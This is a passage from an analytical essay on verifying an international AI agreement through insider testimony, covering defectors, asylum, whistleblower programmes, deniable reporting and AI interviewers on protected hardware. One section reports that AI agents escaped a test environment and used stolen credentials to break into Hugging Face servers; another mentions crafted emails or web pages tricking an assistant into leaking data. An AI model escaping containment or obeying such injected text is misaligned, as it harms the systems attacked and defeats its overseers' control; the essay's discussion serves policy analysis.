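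Pasechnik revealed a programme that the treaty could not, but his case is weak evidence for adding an asylum clause. He defected without one, and the Soviet Union is unlikely to have agreed to help such a person leave. The disclosure also depended on one man's decision, and the programme had been running for many years before a senior scientist defected and described it.

### Curveball and the reward for inventing a violation

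An offer of asylum can also attract people who have nothing true to report. The most damaging example is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

The Germans sent about 100 reports of his interviews to the United States, but the CIA could not question him itself until March 2004, a year after the invasion. Satellite images of one site he described had already shown a wall where he said the lorries drove in and out, but some American analysts explained the wall away as a possible deception.

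In February 2003, Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories, citing the testimony of four Iraqi defectors (PBS, 2003). The four accounts were weaker confirmation than they appeared, because Curveball (Janabi) supplied most of the detail and American military intelligence had warned in 2002 that another of the four was a fabricator. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. In 2011, Janabi told The Guardian that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam. It is unclear how much the hope of asylum also influenced him.

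A treaty that guaranteed asylum would have to deal with many such claims. Suppose it covers 10,000 people in the Prover's AI industry, 20 of them know of a real violation, and one in ten of those comes forward. The Verifier then receives two true reports. If one in a hundred of the others would invent a violation in order to emigrate, it also receives about 100 false ones. If its checks reject 95 per cent of the false reports and only 10 per cent of the true ones, about five false reports and probably both true ones remain. These rates are invented, but with them, even a Prover that had complied with the treaty would face about five accusations that had passed the Verifier's checks.

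The Verifier could discourage false reports by granting asylum only after it had confirmed a report, but this would also discourage honest witnesses. An engineer might describe a real training run and then wait abroad while the Prover moved the chips and deleted the records. If inspectors then found nothing, the engineer could be refused asylum and have to return to the state he or she had accused.

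### Planted and returning defectors

The Prover can also send someone who only pretends to defect. A loyal engineer could deny that a secret project existed, or accuse an innocent laboratory to waste the inspectors' time. To be believed, the engineer would have to reveal some real secrets, preferably ones that the Verifier already knew. In return, the engineer could learn which sites interested the Verifier, which names it had and what it did not know, but would have to report this to the Prover by secret message or by returning.

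Long questioning makes this risk worse. In a structured interview, inspectors might ask a few dozen questions on agreed subjects, but intelligence officers may spend several months asking a defector thousands of questions, showing photographs and testing their theories. If the defector is false, more thorough questioning would reveal more of what the officers know and suspect.

Suspicion can also do harm. The CIA locked up the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko for about three years in the 1960s because some of its officers believed the KGB had sent him. It eventually decided he was genuine. A Verifier that treated defectors this way would lose useful information and discourage others from defecting.

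A genuine defector who goes home can do as much damage as a planted one. During the UN's interview with Kamel, Smidovich told him that inspectors had a copy of an agreement between Iraq and Ukraine, and named the middleman through whom Iraq had ordered missile parts in Britain. Smidovich also admitted that they had found no traces of some of the destruction Kamel described. Zifferero showed Kamel a document that the IAEA suspected was a forgery. Kamel knew all this when he returned to Iraq in February 1996. Saddam's officers had at most a few days to question him before his death, and there is no public evidence that they did.

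The case of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, is harder to interpret. He disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. In July 2010, he went to the office that handled Iran's interests in Washington and asked to go home. He said American agents had kidnapped him, but American officials said he had come willingly, provided useful information and been free to leave. They also said the CIA had arranged to pay him about $5 million.

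Iran welcomed Amiri as a hero, and the Iranian news agency Fars reported that he had brought back valuable information about the CIA. If he had been working for Iran, his American questioners had spent a year revealing their interests to a hostile service. But Iran later imprisoned him and hanged him in August 2016 for giving secrets to the United States. The execution makes it more likely that he was a real defector who changed his mind. Even if he was, Iran could have made him describe everything the Americans had asked.

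An agreement could let insiders choose between asylum and a safe return. The right to return would make it easier for an honest witness to accept an invitation abroad, but anyone who returned could tell the Prover what the Verifier had asked.

### What a true report costs

A true report helps the Verifier most when the violation is serious, other methods would miss it, and inspectors can check the details quickly. Pasechnik's report met the first two conditions. The engineer's report about the undeclared training run could meet all three, because inspectors could look for the chips and compare the dates with electricity records.

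Even a Prover that intends to comply would have reason to refuse to guarantee a right to defect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails if access gives the Verifier too much to gain from a conflict. The guarantee could have this effect, because a senior defector may know where the Prover's forces are weak or which officers are disloyal. The Iraqi intelligence service worried about this.

Defectors and their relatives may face much worse consequences. Kamel was killed after he went back to Iraq on Saddam's promise to forgive him. Frontline reports that the killers also murdered his brother, his father, his sister and her children. The Iraqi media blamed relatives who felt that the defection had dishonoured their tribe, but most people in Iraq would have understood the killings as a warning. Amiri's wife and young son stayed in Iran while he was in the United States, and reports at the time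 suggested that he returned because of threats against his family.

An asylum clause could promise to protect relatives, but the Prover could still threaten them before anyone reported a violation. Harack and colleagues doubt that a Verifier could ever rule out such threats. The Prover might not need to make a threat. If its staff know what happened to an earlier defector's family, it can choose people with close relatives at home for its most secret projects.

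## What AI insiders know that states want to protect

How much a state loses when an engineer defects or says too much in an interview depends on what the engineer can remember. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is about 23 million times the size of the 70,000 digits of pi (about 29 kilobytes) that a student recited in 2015 to set a world record.

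An insider can still copy the weights to a disk, or remember a password that lets someone else copy them. Most of a developer's other secrets are small enough to remember.

| Secret | Can a person carry it in memory? | Can the owner limit the harm after a leak? | Would inspectors need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Hardly, once a rival has a copy | Sometimes, to test the model |
| Training methods | The main ideas, but not all the code | No, though methods become outdated | Rarely |
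| Failed experiments | Yes, in outline | No | Sometimes, to explain what the chips were doing |
| Security weaknesses | Yes | Yes, by fixing them | Rarely, unless they affect monitoring equipment |
| Data-centre locations | Yes | Only by moving or defending the site | Yes |
| Military uses | Yes | Partly, by changing plans | Only if the agreement covers them |
| Unreleased capabilities | Yes | No, though the secret expires when the model comes out | Yes, if the agreement limits what models can do |

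Inspectors usually don't need to know about training methods, so a careful interviewer can avoid asking about them. But inspectors do need to know where the data centres are, and under an agreement on dangerous capabilities they would have to ask what unreleased models can do.

Baker and colleagues want verification to protect sensitive information from theft, "especially models, data, and code". Suitable equipment might check these files without showing them to an inspector. But an engineer who has worked with them remembers what was in them and why the developer abandoned earlier versions, and could tell an inspector both.

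### What a training method is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that leaked training methods were probably the most likely way for China to keep up with American developers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough measure of how much computation such methods save. Using models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computation (2^(12/8)) for the same result, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. With a year's worth of better methods, a rival could replace the hypothetical run of 16,000 chips with one of about 5,700.

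This probably overstates the value of secrets, because much of the progress came from published ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gains in that period to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It also finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so a secret of this kind would help a state with many chips more than one with few. Leading American developers have since become much less open about their methods, so secret ideas may account for more of the recent progress.

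A treaty that limited chips or computation would make good methods more valuable, since neither side could make up for a worse method with more hardware. A leaked method could also make the treaty harder to verify, because a state that needs 5,700 chips for a forbidden model has fewer to hide than one that needs 16,000.

Training secrets may not last long, and insiders are only one way they get out. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its method. Once a developer shows that something works, rivals know what to look for. They may also learn from the product itself. OpenAI, for example, accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output. By September 2026 the United States and China were accusing each other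 of stealing AI model capabilities, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Failed experiments are harder to learn about from outside because they do not appear in products. The research group Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. Much of the rest went into experiments, and a rival who knew which ones had failed could skip them. Inspectors might legitimately ask about a failed run because the Prover has to account for the chips it used. The engineer could answer that the run tested an idea that stopped working above a certain size, and a specialist might recognise the idea from that description.

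It is less clear how much of a method one person can pass on. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. AI research may depend less on such contact, because a competent team can test an idea in code within days. But the contact still matters when comparing interviews with defection. An engineer can give away an idea in a two-hour interview, but a defector can work beside the Verifier's own researchers for years and correct their mistakes.

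### Weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to guard discoveries they had made with AI. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two American companies announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

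The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Even the dates could help a rival judge how quickly the unreleased models were improving.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had not broken the encryption they were working on, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported progress, though less. Private talks about the problem had been going on since the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the Trump administration reportedly asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

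Since outsiders have not seen the methods, they cannot tell whether a person could memorize one. But an engineer could easily remember which system has a weakness, and a rival with a capable model might then find the method on its own. The secret is unusual because others besides the people who know it could reveal it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to their models, including those they use internally, to keep them from helping to develop new attacks.

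Complete secrecy would also have done harm, because banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace vulnerable encryption and will not hurry without a warning. But the warnings came in a confusing order, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the restricted findings. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade faster, citing private reports from AI companies. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week as investors tried to work out how serious the problem was.

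If a treaty covering dangerous capabilities had been in force that autumn, a foreign inspector could legitimately have asked an engineer what the unreleased models could do. By answering honestly, the engineer would have revealed to a rival government a weakness that most of the world had not yet fixed. The engineer could have refused to answer, but refusing to discuss cryptography would also have hinted at the weakness.

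The secret held for months, according to VandeHei, although people at several companies and government agencies must have known about it. This is modest evidence that insiders don't always expose what a large organisation hides. But it is weak evidence of how they would treat a violation, because the companies had broken no agreement and their staff had good reasons to keep quiet.

### Who may travel and who may listen

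China restricts the movement of people who know such secrets. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the managers of state companies. It was now extending the practice to private firms and choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and could not establish how many people the restrictions covered.

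The restrictions later reached some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the relatives of all restricted staff. The reported aim was to stop technology and expertise from reaching the United States. Whether or not Beijing also had defection in mind, an engineer whose family cannot leave has a strong reason to return from a conference abroad.

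These reported approvals are separate from a regulation that took effect on 15 September. Under the regulation, ministries may bar citizens who break rules on exports or technology transfer from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, English translation by Sinocism, 2026). Officials need not inform the person if doing so could affect national security. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not introduce a general requirement for permission to leave. Its limits are still uncertain, and Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses the powers only from actual cases.

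Such controls would complicate interviews in a neutral country, because the state under inspection (the Prover) would decide who could attend. An engineer might accept an invitation and learn of an exit ban only at the airport. A treaty could require the Prover to let chosen interviewees travel, but the Prover might then have to reveal whom it restricts. Since officials restrict people because of their importance, a foreign intelligence service could use the list to decide whom to recruit.

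China may also lose some of the talent the restrictions are meant to keep. Bloomberg notes that they could make it harder for firms to recruit, and that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Engineers who leave early take fewer secrets with them, but China also loses the discoveries they would have made there.

The United States relies more on controlling what people may share. Its Export Administration Regulations treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" may need a licence, even if it happens in conversation. The rules do not apply to published information, or to conversations with permanent residents and people who have received asylum. Whether they cover a particular training method depends on how the government classifies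 that method. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule.

An American engineer who answered a foreign inspector's question about controlled technology could therefore break the law, unless the government had granted an exception. The regulations already make such an exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

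American prosecutors can also charge people with stealing trade secrets, although this is easier when someone takes documents. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential information about the company's AI computing systems into a note-taking program on a work laptop, then uploaded it to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. If Ding had memorised the main ideas instead, investigators would have had far less evidence.

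### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employers can also punish staff for what they tell an outsider who is allowed to question them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

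On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

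Korbak said OpenAI had blamed his dismissal on how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

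The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. To judge whether the researchers shared too much, an outsider would need to know what they shared, which OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep secret. The same problem could arise under a treaty. If a Prover punished an engineer for revealing a trade secret during an interview, the Verifier might suspect retaliation for revealing a violation, and neither could prove its case to other states without disclosing more. States would need to agree beforehand on what interviewees may say, and on someone other than the employer to decide whether they had said too much.

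The case shows that such a dispute can arise even when the employer has invited the outside investigator. It cannot show how often or how severely states would punish interviewees. METR was not working for a rival government, and OpenAI could dismiss the researchers but not imprison them or stop them from leaving the country. They were also free to publish their letter, which an engineer at a secret government laboratory probably could not do.

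### Fewer people who each know more

The number of people who could reveal a secret depends on how much of the work people still do. Baker and colleagues' counts of the contributors to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini cover models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how many people a project would need now that AI systems do some of the research. For example, according to Caputo and colleagues, unreleased AI models developed the theoretical attack that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

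Automation could leave a project with fewer employees who each oversee more of it. Suppose 200 people each know 5 per cent of a project's secrets, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting in a given year. The chance of at least one defection that year is about 18 per cent. If automation reduces the staff to 20 people who each know half the secrets, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, but each defector can reveal ten times as much. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a cautious government may fear the second more because one defection could ruin the project.

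If the Prover had a staff of 20 instead of 200, inspectors could question everyone rather than a sample, and each person might be able to explain what most of the chips had done. But the Prover could also vet and coach 20 people far more thoroughly than 200. The inspectors would also be interviewing people who knew half of everything the Prover wanted to protect.

Automation may instead leave people knowing less. An engineer who approves the results of thousands of automated experiments may not understand why the best one worked, and so could not explain it to a rival. The engineer also might not notice that a few of the experiments served an undeclared project. The engineer's honest denial would then be weaker evidence of compliance, and inspectors would have to rely more on records of what the AI systems did and on the officials who instructed those systems.

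Some witnesses would remain useful even if AI systems did all the research. As long as people install chips, repair cooling systems and manage the electricity supply, they can notice that a supposedly idle hall is running at full power. They may know nothing about how the model works, so the Prover has less to lose by letting inspectors talk to them.

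## Ways to limit what an insider can disclose

Cooling technicians can disclose few secrets, but often only the engineers know what the chips were computing. Negotiators therefore also need ways for inspectors to question engineers without learning everything else they know. Researchers have proposed methods ranging from a conversation on agreed subjects to a single yes-or-no answer. The narrower methods protect more secrets but give inspectors less to follow up.

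### Agreed questions, a neutral site and a third country

Baker and colleagues propose narrowing the scope of interviews, so the questions would resemble those in a whistleblower programme. An inspector might show an engineer the Prover's declaration for one data centre and ask whether it omits a training run or whether anyone has moved chips elsewhere. An agreed list of questions prevents the inspector from asking about, say, a nearby weapons programme, but it also rules out unexpected follow-up questions and makes the answers easier to rehearse. If the Prover's officials attend, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, the Prover can also punish anyone who departs from the rehearsed answers.

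States could also delay disclosure. Harack and colleagues describe "cryptographic escrow", in which a state commits to information now and reveals it later. They suggest it for facts such as the locations of sensitive sites, but it could also work for an engineer's written answers. The Verifier would at first receive only a short code calculated from the text, and the code would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The Prover would reveal the text if a dispute arose, by which time many of the technical details might be out of date. However, a lie could go unnoticed until then.

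Holding interviews at a neutral site restricts who can listen, but the engineer can still say anything. If a third country guards the building and both sides search it for microphones, the Prover cannot overhear the interview and the Verifier will find it harder to record it secretly. Inspectors may get franker answers there than at the laboratory, though they cannot ask the engineer to point at a machine or fetch a logbook. The Prover's managers still know which engineers went and can question them when they return.

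Harack and colleagues suggest giving an insider who cannot safely return permanent sanctuary, with their family, in a third state allied with neither side. The Verifier's intelligence service, which nobody can restrain after an ordinary defection, would no longer do the questioning. The host could admit only treaty inspectors, for a fixed number of sessions. But the Verifier would lose the months of questioning that help it recognise a false defector, and the Prover would have to trust the host to keep foreign spies away from the insider. Moving abroad would also reveal the insider's identity to the Prover, and would not protect relatives who stay behind.

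Rivals have rarely relied on outsiders in this way. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral arms control agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58.

### Regular visits and a supervised computer

Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programme assumes that the Prover may block reports as well as punish the people who make them. Encryption protects a message on its way to the Verifier, but not an engineer typing in front of a hidden camera or on a computer the employer has tampered with. The Prover would therefore have to send relevant staff regularly to a Verifier-secured building near their offices. Going there would not look suspicious because many colleagues would make the same trip. All visits would last equally long, so that whistleblowers would not stand out by staying longer.

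The choice of visitors depends on the suspected violation. Researchers who worked on a declared model might notice a false statement about its origin, while builders, guards, electricity suppliers and accountants might know about a hidden data centre. Sending everyone would be impractical, since companies such as the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 employees. The Verifier could check whether the Prover had left out important people or sent impostors by looking at publications and social media, comparing the number of staff with what is normal for such work, and testing whether visitors know what their jobs require. The visitors could also report the deception themselves. Some groups are small enough that almost all their members could be sent. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, whose skills a Prover might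 need to defeat monitoring equipment.

An engineer may know what a hall full of chips was doing without knowing what the Prover told the Verifier about it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting visitors check the Prover's declarations on a personal computer:

1. The Prover loads information such as training code and a record of which projects used which chips.
2. The engineer reads the parts that concern his or her own work. A representative of each state supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
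3. The Verifier extracts a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the files. If it matches the hash of what the Prover has declared elsewhere, the Prover has not shown its staff a different version.

The Verifier never sees the files, and the Prover cannot see what the engineer was reading when he or she paused. In the hypothetical case, the engineer would find a declaration that the chips had spent four months serving existing models and would know it was false.

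The two states would agree beforehand on how much the engineer could disclose. Baker and colleagues would protect the disclosure of a general description of the violation and information that helps inspectors investigate it. They would not allow anyone to transfer models, data or code, except through equipment that keeps them confidential. The states could also agree on what the Verifier may ask or tell visitors, so that the Prover could find out from its own staff if the Verifier was pressing them for trade secrets. This would protect the Prover but also give its managers a legitimate reason to ask every returning engineer what happened in the room.

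Baker and colleagues list training, hiring practices, public support from political and industry leaders, asylum and money as ways to encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps to secure, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A treaty violation might produce no fine, so states would probably need a fund to pay for reports. Paying only for reports that the Verifier can confirm independently would discourage fabricated reports, but it would also discourage some honest witnesses, as would granting asylum on the same terms.

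### Selection, loyalty and intimidation

Harack and colleagues consider a similar programme, in which people who are certain to know the relevant facts regularly visit a neutral facility. They think a determined Prover could defeat it by hiding the violation from everyone who takes part, giving the work only to loyal staff, or privately threatening potential whistleblowers and their families.

Baker and colleagues' best answer is to the first problem. Visitors can say if an important colleague is missing, but only if they know that the colleague exists. Harack and colleagues add that strict controls on a laboratory's computers could show who had seen which information, and when. On loyalty, Baker and colleagues concede that a Prover might divide up the work and choose its staff so well that every accomplice lies. Visits of equal length make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but the Prover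 could threaten to punish everyone who might have reported, or convince its staff that its spies would get the whistleblower's name from the Verifier.

Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armies or secret government projects. A large commercial AI laboratory falls in between. Its engineers have friends at other companies and can often find another job, so they are harder to isolate than the staff of a weapons institute. If the government moves the forbidden work into such an institute, the visits from the commercial laboratory will reveal much less.

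### One yes or no from each person

As a theoretical ideal, Harack and colleagues describe a system that takes one yes-or-no answer from each visitor and combines many answers before reporting the result to both states. A related design lets a large group use a digital system over many days and releases anonymised data only at the end. A pooled total cannot contain a training method or the location of a base. Inspectors also cannot learn from it where to look, so its main use would be to justify another check, such as an inspection.

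Honest mistakes can make the total hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of the 200 people in a laboratory know of a violation, and each reports it with probability 0.2. Anyone who doesn't know of a violation reports one by mistake with probability 0.01, perhaps because they misunderstood the rules. The chance of at least one true report is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. But if the laboratory is complying, all 200 people can make a mistake, and the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. A single report is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The Verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring more reports before it acts.

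| Reports needed to raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at a complying laboratory | Chance of an alarm at the violating laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 91% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 56% |
| 5 | 5% | 35% |

The last column includes mistaken reports, which the pooled total does not separate from true ones. With a threshold of five, false alarms are rare, but the Verifier misses almost two-thirds of violations. With a threshold of three, it catches most violations but also raises a false alarm at nearly a third of complying laboratories. States might accept that many false alarms if each led only to an extra inspection, but would be unlikely to if each led to sanctions.

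More rounds of reporting could help. If staff answered four times a year, and each answer were independent of the last, a threshold of 13 reports a year would catch about 80 per cent of violations, with a false alarm rate of about 6 per cent. But the answers may not be independent, because someone who misunderstands a rule in March will probably still misunderstand it in June, and someone too frightened to report may stay frightened all year.

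The Prover can also undo much of the benefit. If threats halve the chance that each of the 10 people will report, a single round with a threshold of five detects the violation only 16 per cent of the time. If the Prover keeps all 10 out of the programme, the chance of an alarm is about 4 per cent, and any alarm would be unrelated to the violation.

Thresholds may also make witnesses less willing to report. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models an offender who can commit several offences against witnesses who fear retaliation. If the punishment is severe and a court adds up the accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, the witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative. An engineer who knows of a treaty violation might likewise see little point in risking a report that achieves nothing unless four colleagues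 also report. But the 10 people in the example all know about the same violation, so each has more reason to expect others to report than a witness to a separate offence would.

Yes-or-no answers limit what an insider can disclose only if the question stays the same. A Verifier that could choose a new question at each visit could learn a great deal, since 20 such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Full anonymity also conflicts with the incentives in Baker and colleagues' programme, because nobody can pay or shelter an unidentifiable whistleblower.

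### Reports that a whistleblower can deny

If inspections happen only after a report, the Prover can infer from any inspection that somebody talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game with three players. A "monitor" sees whether an "agent" misbehaves and can tell a "principal", who decides whether to intervene. The agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. When interventions depend closely on what the monitor says, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor reported misbehaviour, which makes the threat more effective. A principal who responds too readily to reports will therefore stop receiving them. The solution is to make interventions depend less closely on reports, for example by sometimes intervening without one. A treaty could do this by requiring random inspections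 of some data centres.

Adding random errors to reports can have a similar effect. In "hard garbling", the system records some answers as "yes", whatever the person said. Someone whose recorded answer is "yes" can plausibly deny having reported anything.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers in 2021 and asked whether their supervisors had harassed them. They told some workers that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes".

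| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.53% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.78% | 4.8 percentage points |

These figures leave out the automatic answers, which researchers can subtract because they know how many to expect. If 2 per cent of people would themselves answer yes, about 21.6 per cent of the recorded answers will be yes (20 per cent plus 2 per cent of the remaining 80). Subtracting 20 and dividing by 0.8 recovers the 2 per cent.

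Other interviewers chatted with workers to build trust or did not ask for the names of their supervisors and teams. Neither approach clearly increased reporting, and Boudreau and colleagues found that they could not calculate how harassment was spread across teams without the team names. Deniability may therefore reassure people more than building trust or asking for fewer identifying details. But the workers were reporting harm to themselves, and the company's senior managers wanted to know about it. An engineer who reports a government's secret project faces a more dangerous opponent and perhaps has less personal reason to speak.

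Deniability also gives less protection to people the Prover already suspects. In the laboratory of 200, each of the 10 who know of the violation says yes with probability 0.2. If the Prover steals the garbled records and finds a "yes" beside one of those 10 names, the probability that the person really reported rises from 20 to 56 per cent. The system should therefore not store even garbled answers with names.

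Garbling can also make the true reports hard to detect. If the system decides separately for each of the 200 people whether to record an automatic "yes", the number of automatic answers will typically vary by about six either way, while the example produces only two true reports on average. The system could avoid this variation by choosing exactly 40 people at random each time. An alarm set at 44 "yes" answers would then go off at about 8 per cent of complying laboratories and detect about 38 per cent of violations, roughly matching the ungarbled system. If deniability doubled the chance that each of the 10 reported, detection would rise to about 73 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would, but reports of physical and sexual harassment in Bangladesh more than tripled with garbling.

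### AI interviewers that forget

An AI system could hold a full conversation with an engineer and pass on almost none of it. Baker and colleagues discuss using AI auditors to check models and code. Like human inspectors, these auditors could devise new tests during an inspection, and their operators could afterwards erase what the auditors had learned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rivals who do not trust each other's staff could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test models.

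An AI interviewer could extend the idea to people. It could ask the engineer what the chips had done for four months, compare the answers with the declaration and with colleagues' accounts, and release only a verdict of "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unresolved". It could also ask about the weapons programme next door if that explained a gap in the electricity records, because the Verifier would never receive the answer.

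Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have built much of what this would need. They run a language model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that other software cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the code inside, together with a random number that the other party has just chosen. Each party can then check that the agreed program is running now and that nobody is replaying an old signature. In one example, Alice has a confidential medical note, and Bob wants to learn only whether the symptoms fit a particular heart condition.

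Even on protected hardware, the model's answer can reveal the note. Duddu and He train the model to resist attempts to make it repeat sensitive text, and add a second component that checks its answers and rewrites any that paraphrase the text. In tests on three applications, they found negligible leakage, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

An arms control interview would be harder to protect. In Duddu and He's system, the owner of the data defines what is sensitive. But a Prover may not know which harmless remarks could together reveal a secret, and a list of everything it wanted to hide would be a valuable target for spies. A one-word verdict avoids most of this problem, but all parties must still trust the hardware manufacturer. Duddu and He mention Intel and Nvidia as examples, and both are American, which would give China an obvious reason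 to object. Their analysis also leaves out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use.

An AI interviewer would also need protection from the interviewee. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes research in which a crafted email or web page could trick an AI assistant into leaking sensitive information. A coached engineer might try the same in conversation, to find out what a colleague had told the system earlier. Even if the system's memory is erased, the engineer can still remember the questions and report them to the Prover.

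The Verifier would receive a verdict without reasons. It could not tell whether "inconsistent" meant a lie or a forgotten date, and it would have little evidence to show other governments. A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help show that the system calculated its verdict correctly. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* points to earlier results that limit how efficiently anyone can check some of these computations, even without a privacy requirement. More fundamentally, the proof could show that the agreed program had judged the engineer's answers "consistent", but not that the answers were true.

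Human inspectors could imitate part of this design. Baker and colleagues mention limiting auditors to very short intermediate findings and even physically isolating those who volunteer for it. Isolated inspectors could follow up an odd answer with more judgement than a machine that Prover and Verifier had both approved. But they would still remember the secrets when they left, so someone would have to decide how long to isolate them until the secrets became harmless.

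As AI systems do more of the research, they could also become witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this training, but the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers. It is uncertain how readily such systems would disclose information. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents negotiated in an environment designed to delete what they disclosed if they reached no deal. When the agents received a successful security check instead of just being told that the environment was safe, seven of the ten models disclosed more and three disclosed less.

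### Can a Prover check what leaves the room?

All these designs depend on the Prover believing that its other secrets will stay protected. Daley proposes a standard for this, which he calls "filterability". A monitoring method is filterable if states can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else it might reveal, and if the inspected state can check what the method collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not have seen does not meet this standard.

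Daley wants a technical body to specify what each method can reveal, given clear assumptions about the adversary. He also wants it to test for leaks when the Verifier repeats its queries or combines the results with other data, limit how long anyone keeps information, and give the inspected state records it can audit. He cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that these experiments do not show that a whole verification system could be filtered against a hostile state.

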